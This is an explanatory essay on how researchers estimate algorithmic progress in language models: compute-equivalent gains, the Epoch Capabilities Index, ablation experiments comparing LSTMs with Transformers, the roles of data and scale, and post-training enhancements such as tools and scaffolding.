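Ho and colleagues extrapolated the rate over 2014–2023 and got a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. However, no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Researchers in 2014 did not train language models with huge amounts of compute, so there are no old models for today's small ones to match.

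The same data contain little information about how the gains arose. Adding a separate term for the Transformer gave it a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. When Ho and colleagues removed all the Transformers to test whether older networks showed the same trend, the central estimate barely changed but was no longer statistically significant. Formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted the left-out models almost as well as the chosen formula, so it is unclear from the data whether better methods shift the scaling curve sideways or make it steeper.

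Another problem is that developers choose how much compute and data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 formula treats all developers as having equally good methods in a given year, when some are ahead. A company with better methods might be able to release the leading model using less data than its rivals. Models trained on less data would then be better than their data alone would make them, so the regression would estimate that data has little effect and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time.

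Whitfill found a hint of this in the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed but about 0.04 in the regression. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the growth rate could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, progress would fall from threefold a year to roughly 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

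The bias can go the other way if the companies with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the real dataset sizes and dates, the true rate was 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% when quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Collecting more models of the same kind would not remove this error.

### One score from many benchmarks

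Loss on Wikipedia text misses the gains from post-training, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The S-shaped curve described in the previous section has this formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

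On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.0 and a slope of 2, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score about 77%, and GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, about 96%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same slope, GPT-4 should score 11% and GPT-5 50%. Because GPT-5 is already near the maximum score on the first benchmark, the second leaves much more room to measure further progress.

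Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If model A shares some benchmarks with model B, and B shares others with model C, then A and C can be compared through B's results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They used least squares to fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1.

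The fit did not use dates or compute, so it did not assume that capability rises with either. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Randomly dropping benchmarks changed this estimate only slightly. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that AI companies publicize, but the difference was not statistically significant.

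### What an ECI point means

The ECI is the continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 ECI points. The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Equal differences are comparable in theory, because they have the same effect on the odds of success on a benchmark of suitable difficulty.

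A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of anything outside it, such as percentage points on a test. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, but that observed relationship could change. A highly specialized model can score low despite excelling in its field, and models with equal pretraining loss can have different scores. Scores also shift slightly when new results are added, even for models with no new results.

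Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with 90% intervals of about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165. The long-term trend is much clearer. The highest score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches 166 in late September, which matches the score of GPT-6 Astra. However, the line relates scores only to dates, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute the next model needs.

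### The estimate of sixfold a year

To account for compute, Ho and colleagues estimated k and b separately. Within a family of models that share the same data and methods, differences in capability should come from compute alone, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. They had enough data for three families (Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

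They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's capability, which left a value of b for each model. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

This result is very sensitive to k, which appears twice in the calculation. If compute adds less capability, better methods must have added more, and each unit they added then converts into a larger amount of compute. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, or 1.48 units of natural log. Subtracting 1.48 × k from 0.55 leaves the yearly gain from better methods:

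| Source of k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Implied yearly saving in compute | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× | 20× |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6× | 6× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 4.8× | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.6× | 4× |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.8× | 2.7× |

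The rough calculation nearly reproduces the published estimates, so almost all the disagreement between them comes from their different values of k. Every row fits the same history of rising scores. If k were 0.37, growth in compute would explain the whole trend, with no contribution from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a k of about 0.27, which would imply a saving of only 1.7-fold a year.

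The last row of the table mixes old and new methods. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the row's estimate of the effect of compute includes some of the gains from methods. This makes k too high and the saving too low. At the other end, Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no clear reason to exclude it. Including the confidence intervals for each family, their estimates range from no saving to 50-fold a year. The sixfold figure is best read as the middle of that range.

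### Checking the estimate without a formula

Ho and colleagues also checked the result more directly. Within a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide, they took the first model with a known amount of training compute and each later model that used less compute than any before it. They then fitted a line through these models to get the yearly reduction in compute. This method needs no value for k, because the models are about equally capable.

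The ten usable bands gave yearly reductions in compute from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The two largest reductions, 400-fold and 300-fold, came from bands at 1.2–1.5 and 1.3–1.6, which overlap and so share many models. The two highest bands, which started at 2.0 and 2.1, each gave only a 2-fold reduction. A parallel check measured the rise in capability at roughly fixed compute. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, equivalent to about 11 times the compute at a k of 0.168.

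Both medians are higher than six, but the method can produce absurd results when release dates are close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in one month, compounded for a year, is 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Nobody's methods improved that fast; the two companies differed in how efficiently they trained their models.

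### Catching up with an existing level

Another analysis from late 2025 used a similar method on models from 2023 to 2025 and produced the fastest of the well-known estimates. It combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For thresholds spaced five points apart on the index, the analyst found the first model to reach each one and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of the line through these models gave the rate for that threshold.

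The compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold a year at the median across thresholds. An average weighted towards the thresholds with more data gave 57-fold, usually rounded to 60. At these rates, the compute needed halved every two to three months. As a check, the analyst compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it and used roughly a tenth of the compute.

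A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A model like that sets a high starting point for compute, so the next company to reach the same level appears to have made an enormous advance in efficiency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, matched Grok 3 about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute.

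The analyst reran the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not responsible for the result, but still doubted the method because the rates for individual thresholds varied so much, from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Including less certain compute estimates produced rates in the billions and higher.

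Some of this variation comes from always picking the model with the lowest compute. If the compute estimates contain random errors, those that are too low are the most likely to set a record. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold, partly because the database entries for two small models were wrong. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra inference compute that the analysis does not count. Despite their dispute, the analyst and the critic made fairly similar predictions of how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. The analyst predicted about 20-fold less and the critic about 13-fold less.

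### Why catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier

The *catch-up* rate is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The *frontier* rate is how quickly better methods raise the best capability available from a given amount of compute, expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. The two rates would be equal if every developer used the best methods of its time and each improvement reduced the compute needed for every level of capability by the same factor, but neither condition holds.

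Suppose that the best methods become three times more efficient each year. A company reaches a new level of capability with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times less efficient than the best then available. A year later, a rival reaches the same level using the best methods, which are now three times more efficient than they were, and training data written by the first company's model, which reduces the compute needed by a further factor of three. The rival needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 27-fold reduction, although the best methods improved only threefold over the year.

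The example also shows why the catch-up rate is a poor guide to the next advance. The rival had a model to learn from and knew that the level was within reach, but a company trying to go beyond every existing model has neither advantage. The catch-up rate is the right measure for estimating how soon weaker companies or criminals could train a model as dangerous as today's best, while forecasts of AI beyond the current frontier require the other measure.

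*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a rate of sixfold a year when it followed the most capable models, and ninefold when it followed the models with the most efficient methods. The frontier rate could even be higher than the catch-up rate if the old methods had almost stopped improving with more compute.

Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess that training efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho is uneasy about this figure because it would imply that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, a fairly similar model released almost six years earlier. Better training data probably accounts for much of the difference, and experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that growth in compute explains much of the measured trend. Ho gets a lower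 estimate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Unknown compute and unexplored levels

The companies with the best models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. That figure includes post-training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there notes that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

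An error that is the same for every model's compute estimate would not affect the estimated rate of progress, but one that grows over time would. Suppose the compute estimate is right for the first model in a two-year trend and three times too high for the last. Some of the gains from better methods would then be attributed to compute, and the estimated yearly growth in those gains would be too low by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If the measured rate were sixfold a year, the true rate would be about tenfold. Distillation and synthetic data cause the opposite error when the count leaves out the compute they rely on, which Epoch AI notes often happens.

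The data also cover a limited range of capability. On the ECI scale of September 2026, the Llama models used to estimate k score between about 96 and 129. Ho and colleagues applied that slope to models as capable as GPT-5, at 150, and using it for the latest models extends it to 166. The most capable of the three families, Llama 3.1, had the lowest k. Three families are too few to show whether this is a quirk of Llama 3.1 or whether each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability at higher levels.

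At still higher levels, the scale depends on finding harder tests. The S-shaped curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so if a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, the best fit would push its estimated capability up without limit. Ho and colleagues' program includes a penalty on extreme values that would keep the estimate finite, but the score would then depend on the size of the penalty. Two models with perfect marks on the same tests would get the same score however much they differed in ability.

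## Controlled training experiments

Experiments can show which methods produced the gains by adding or removing one improvement while everything else stays the same. Statistics on past models can't show this, because networks, data and compute all changed together. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers outside the big companies run them on small models. The largest runs in this section used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

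### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and revised a year later, Hans Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. That loss is a perplexity of about 200, at which models still predict text poorly.

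| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
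| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The researchers also built a "retro" Transformer by changing four components back at once to something close to the original 2017 design. Based on the results for each component separately, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. This discrepancy explains most of the shortfall described earlier for the whole step from an LSTM (7.9 instead of 21.7), since the prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both cases.

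The discrepancy also depends on how one estimates the gain. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted through runs of several sizes. The training curves of individual models give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. Improvements probably overlap, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

Either way, the gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from past models. In the first version of the study, switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer was equivalent to using 6.3 times the compute at this scale. The researchers added estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, all four gains come to about 60-fold, which leaves a factor of more than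 350 unexplained.

### The same methods at two sizes

The missing factor might appear only in larger models. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this when they built their benchmark scale, but researchers can test it experimentally by measuring the same improvement in models of different sizes.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran controlled training experiments with nanoGPT, public code for training small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and *compute-dependent* if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They trained every model for 50,000 steps. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the altered model took to reach the same loss. If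 the altered model never reached that loss, they used the altered model's best loss as the target instead.

| Method | Expected type | CEG at about 50 million parameters | CEG at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
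| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined gain of about 3.5 is the study's best-known result. It shows that better methods can help even without a large computer, the point Sanderson and colleagues wanted to make about export controls on chips. The improvements also overlapped little. Multiplying the three separate gains predicts 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, both within about 7% of the measured result.

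But the combined gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods don't look compute-independent by the study's definition. One possible reason is that 50,000 steps is a short run. The full-size nanoGPT model needs about 600,000 steps to converge, and a method that mainly speeds up early training would look better in a short run than in a complete one.

Both compute-dependent methods appear to go from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grows, but these results are less reliable. The study reports CEGs of 0.93 and 0.96 at the larger size, yet it also reports lower losses for both methods than for the baseline, which under its formula should give CEGs of at least 1.

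A count of FLOP doesn't capture the time saved by FlashAttention, which reorganizes how a chip moves data through its memory while doing essentially the same calculation. Its CEG is therefore close to 1, even though it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A company could use the time saved to train on more data, and the gain would then count as extra training compute.

The choice of methods also limits the study. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that the researchers picked algorithms that recurred across model families, because these were more likely to be real improvements. They left out mixture of experts, one of the methods they most expected to improve with compute, because it was too hard to implement at this scale.

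### LSTMs against Transformers

The clearest evidence of scale dependence comes from comparing LSTMs with Transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same collection of web text. It tuned the learning rate of each design at several sizes, then fitted a scaling law to the best results.

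The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. As compute grew, the modern and retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as each other, and so did Transformers trained with the two optimizers. Unlike the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, most of the changes in the first table therefore seem to have a roughly constant multiplier.

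Another scale-dependent gain comes from how developers divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 analysis recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found with the Chinchilla model that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The gain from switching to the newer advice increases with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas instead of training models to measure it.

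They then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 725-fold gain, rebalancing model size and data gave 3.7-fold, and changes with constant multipliers gave 2.6-fold. The total was 6,930-fold, within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000-fold estimate. The first two gains, which depend on scale, made up 89% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude. The November 2026 revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold, but the scale-dependent share barely changed, at 88%.

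Almost all of that total is extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The extrapolated advantage depends heavily on how the results are read. Epoch AI places the 26-fold gap at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Forethought gives a 28-fold gap at about 10¹⁷. On logarithmic axes, a straight line from the 6.3-fold gap at 10¹⁵ FLOP through Epoch AI's point gives an advantage of about 5,900-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while a line through Forethought's point gives about 1,300-fold.

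The LSTMs also may not have been tuned as well as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have had little reason to do the same for LSTMs. Dropout was standard for LSTMs on small datasets, but turning it off lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Further tuning could narrow the gap or change its slope.

Still, the extrapolated 91-fold gain for 2017 roughly agrees with other estimates of the Transformer's early advantage. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20-fold to 50-fold from the original translation results, and Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated about 60-fold. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size at 10²² FLOP remains uncertain.

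### How growth in compute can look like invention

As the earlier example showed, training ever larger Transformers can raise efficiency relative to an LSTM by 63% a year, or about 50-fold over eight years, without any new inventions. Someone who saw only the release dates and results might conclude that developers had made a useful discovery every few months.

The regressions in the previous section are vulnerable to this mistake. They have no term for the extra benefit that a Transformer gets from a larger training run, so the date term absorbs much of it.

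Forethought estimates the size of the effect using the first version of the study. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower rate is misleading, because most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers, rather than from steady progress.

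This changes what a forecaster should expect if growth in compute slows. Gains from a steady supply of inventions could continue on the same computers, but gains from using a few inventions at ever larger scales would slow too. In that case, small developers would also have gained much less than large ones from the same published methods, so a rate of progress measured at the frontier would not apply to them.

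Epoch AI notes in a February 2026 essay that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data a more likely cause.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied the training data, which the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers had held fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, which covered its design, optimizer and settings. They then trained models on combinations of the two, including old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data.

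The training recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on far larger collections of web pages, from which a trained classifier selected the most useful text.

Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They did not use pretraining loss because it would have favored models whose training data resembled the test text. The benchmark scores were noisier, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

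At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved results as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and six years of better training recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any interaction between them. If the gains multiply fully, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than the threefold a year usually estimated from past models, but the 1.9-fold figure is based on public recipes and datasets and covers only pretraining.

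The advantage of data over models may not hold for larger runs. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Heavy filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it many times, which tends to give worse results than using a larger, less selective dataset. The experiment also does not cover synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely.

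Patel and Han argue that work on models contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, and they warn against concluding that it mattered little. As models grow and runs get longer, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to finish. A method that prevents a run at 10²⁵ FLOP from failing might have no measurable benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where training works without it. Its multiplier would be 1 in the small experiment and might be impossible to measure in the large run, because there might be no working model without the method to compare against.

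### Measuring again at each new scale

Growth in compute inflates the measured gain from a method only if it happens after the method is introduced and before the gain is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion*, argues that the distortion is therefore small for AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months against recent methods.

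In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems would take over AI research and improve their own methods so fast that progress accelerates while computing hardware barely grows. In a common model, the outcome depends on r, which researchers estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates of r that include the effects of growing compute would be too high for a period when compute stays fixed.

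Davidson illustrates the correction with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should instead ask how the 2026 methods perform with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that performance, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

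Suppose a company trains a longer series of models, each with ten times the compute of the last. It switches from method A to method B for the second model and invents nothing else. Method B's multiplier is 2 at 10²³ FLOP and doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the small experiments.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Method | Gain over method A at this compute | Gain over the last run's method at this compute | Gain over the last run's method at the last run's compute |
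|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²³ | A | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10²⁶ | B | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Efficiency seems to double with each run after the switch if every run is measured against method A. Comparing each run with the previous run's method removes those false gains, since the third and fourth runs use nothing new. The only remaining error is in the second run, which shows a gain of 4 instead of 2 because compute grew tenfold between the two measurements. If compute grew 4.4-fold a year and the company measured every three months, compute would grow only about 1.45-fold between measurements, and the measured gain would be 2.2. Davidson's argument therefore holds for this kind of error.

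The remaining error matters if r is close to 1, and Epoch AI reports existing estimates on both sides of 1. In Davidson's yearly example, correcting the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate by about 24%, which would reduce an estimated r of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold. If measuring every three months cut the error to a quarter, r would fall only to about 1.1.

Measuring gains frequently requires a reliable scaling curve for the previous method at each comparison, and consistent errors compound. If every quarterly gain were 5% too high, the total after three years would be 80% too high. The chained total also isn't a multiplier relative to the original method. In the example, method A would need 16 times the compute to match the last model, so multiplying that model's compute by 4 or 2 would not give its effective compute on method A's scale.

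Re-measuring also can't show which methods researchers would have found without larger runs. Some past gains came from methods that only help at large scale, which a company with fixed compute might never discover. Forethought notes that this could make past rates misleading in either direction, because a future level of compute might make many more discoveries possible than earlier levels did.

Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the figures needed to check that guess. The argument also gives little support to outside estimates of progress that compare methods many years apart, such as the 22,000-fold figure.

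### What small runs cannot show

A small experiment can show that two methods improve at different rates as compute increases, but not whether that difference persists at larger scales. Epoch AI notes that scale dependence may itself change with scale. A scaling curve that steepens between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP could flatten before 10²⁵ FLOP, and better data could also change its slope.

Small models also can't do most of the tasks that people now care about. Patel and Han needed easy questions to get useful scores, and a long programming task can't be used to compare two training methods if the model fails every attempt. Reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, has the same problem. Multipliers for such methods have to be measured on larger models.

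Some of the extrapolations could be checked at slightly larger scales with little compute. A Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP should match an LSTM trained with between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, according to the two rough lines drawn earlier. That is less than one A100 chip could perform in a week at its top speed, although LSTMs would use the chip much less efficiently. Testing the 6,930-fold total directly, however, would take an LSTM run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match what newer methods could do with the compute of 2023. That is nearly the 10²⁶ FLOP that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

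## Gains from tools, scaffolding and reasoning training

Developers keep improving a model after pretraining. They teach it to use tools, train it to reason at length before answering, or run it inside *scaffolding*, software that lets it plan, call tools and check its work in steps. Researchers measure these gains on benchmarks and express them as the extra training compute that would produce the same improvement.

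### Turning test scores into compute

Suppose a developer trains a family of models of increasing size and finds that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a science test. One of the models, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scores 40%. With a search tool it scores 55%. A plain model would need one and a half tenfold increases to gain the same 15 points, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the tool is:

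10^(15/10) ≈ 32

The developer would have to use about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a plain model to match the one with the tool. This estimate depends heavily on how much the score rises with compute. The same tool would have a CEG of 5.6 if ten times the compute added 20 points, and 1,000 if it added only 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied this method in December 2023 to a range of *post-training enhancements*, using results that other researchers had published. One enhancement improved the training of a *verifier*, a second model that rates candidate solutions to a math problem so that the system can submit the best one. Verifiers were usually trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. Training on whether each step was correct raised the system's score by 8 points. Increasing pretraining compute about 200-fold had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores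 rise linearly with log compute, the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Few papers tested enough model sizes to draw such a line, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small enhanced model that outperformed a larger plain one. For example, a small version of GPT-3 with an earlier kind of verifier beat the full version on math word problems. The full version took about 26 times as much compute to train, and a plain model would need even more to match the enhanced one, so 26 is a lower bound on the CEG.

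Such bounds partly depend on which models companies happened to build. Putting worked examples in the prompt also has a figure of 26, because both comparisons used the same two sizes of GPT-3. Selection also biases the estimates upward. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest value they found on each benchmark, and researchers who propose a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best.

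### The 2023 survey

The survey divided the enhancements into five types. This table gives one example of each:

| Type | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model with a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | *Chain of thought*: asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
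| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and revises many attempts | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks from 100 attempts | Over 26 on math problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better fine-tuning data | Minerva, which learned from carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on math | 10% | 1× |

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and many had a CEG above 20. Most of the individual figures are lower bounds, so the actual gains could be larger. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute needed to run the model stayed the same for some enhancements and rose a hundredfold or more for others.

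These compute figures leave out human labor. Training the step-by-step verifier took only about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds a step.

The figure for chain of thought is less reliable than it looks because it came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. Extra compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made chain-of-thought prompting look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic's models, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The result on the eighth was meaningless because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. The new tests also involved less math, the subject in which chain of thought helps most.

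All these numbers are for models from 2023 or earlier. Companies have since built some of the enhancements into training, and a model that already reasons step by step presumably gains little from being prompted to do so. Multiplying the effective compute of a 2026 model by the old figure for chain of thought would count the gain from step-by-step reasoning twice.

### Gains that vary, overlap or have no finite value

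Toolformer had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 20 on factual questions but no gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions and none on many standard language tests. The 3,900 is the product of two gains, 30 from human demonstrations and 130 from human ratings. It was measured by asking people which answers they preferred, which is also what the training had optimized.

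Minerva is an extreme example of this variation. For this model, Davidson and colleagues had enough data to fit a line to the plain models' scores on four tests. They then estimated the CEG of fine-tuning alone and of fine-tuning combined with a *majority vote*, in which the model attempts each problem many times and submits its most common answer.

| Enhancement | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
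|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning and majority vote | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

Davidson and colleagues considered some of these values implausibly high. MATH and OCWCourses were the hardest of the four tests, and extra compute barely improved the plain models' scores on them, so the estimated compute needed to match even a moderate gain was enormous. A high CEG can mean that an enhancement is very good or that pretraining is a poor way to improve on that test.

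The same table shows why multiplying gains can be misleading. Adding the majority vote multiplied the CEG by about 700 on MATH but by only 1.2 on GSM8K, so no single factor for voting would give the right total on both. Researchers added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, and raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the score slightly when added, and one accounted for 3.8 of the 5.5 percentage points gained.

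Epoch AI's 2023 study *Trading off compute in training and inference* attributes such overlaps to techniques working through the same mechanism. A verifier and a majority vote, for example, both choose among many attempts, so a system that has one has less to gain from the other. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, but had too few studies that tested them both separately and together to measure the effect.

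A more basic problem is that some gains from scaffolding have no finite CEG. By 2023, researchers had built an agent that collected items in the game *Minecraft* and another that planned chemical syntheses and controlled laboratory equipment to carry them out. A language model without scaffolding can do neither, however much compute is used to pretrain it.

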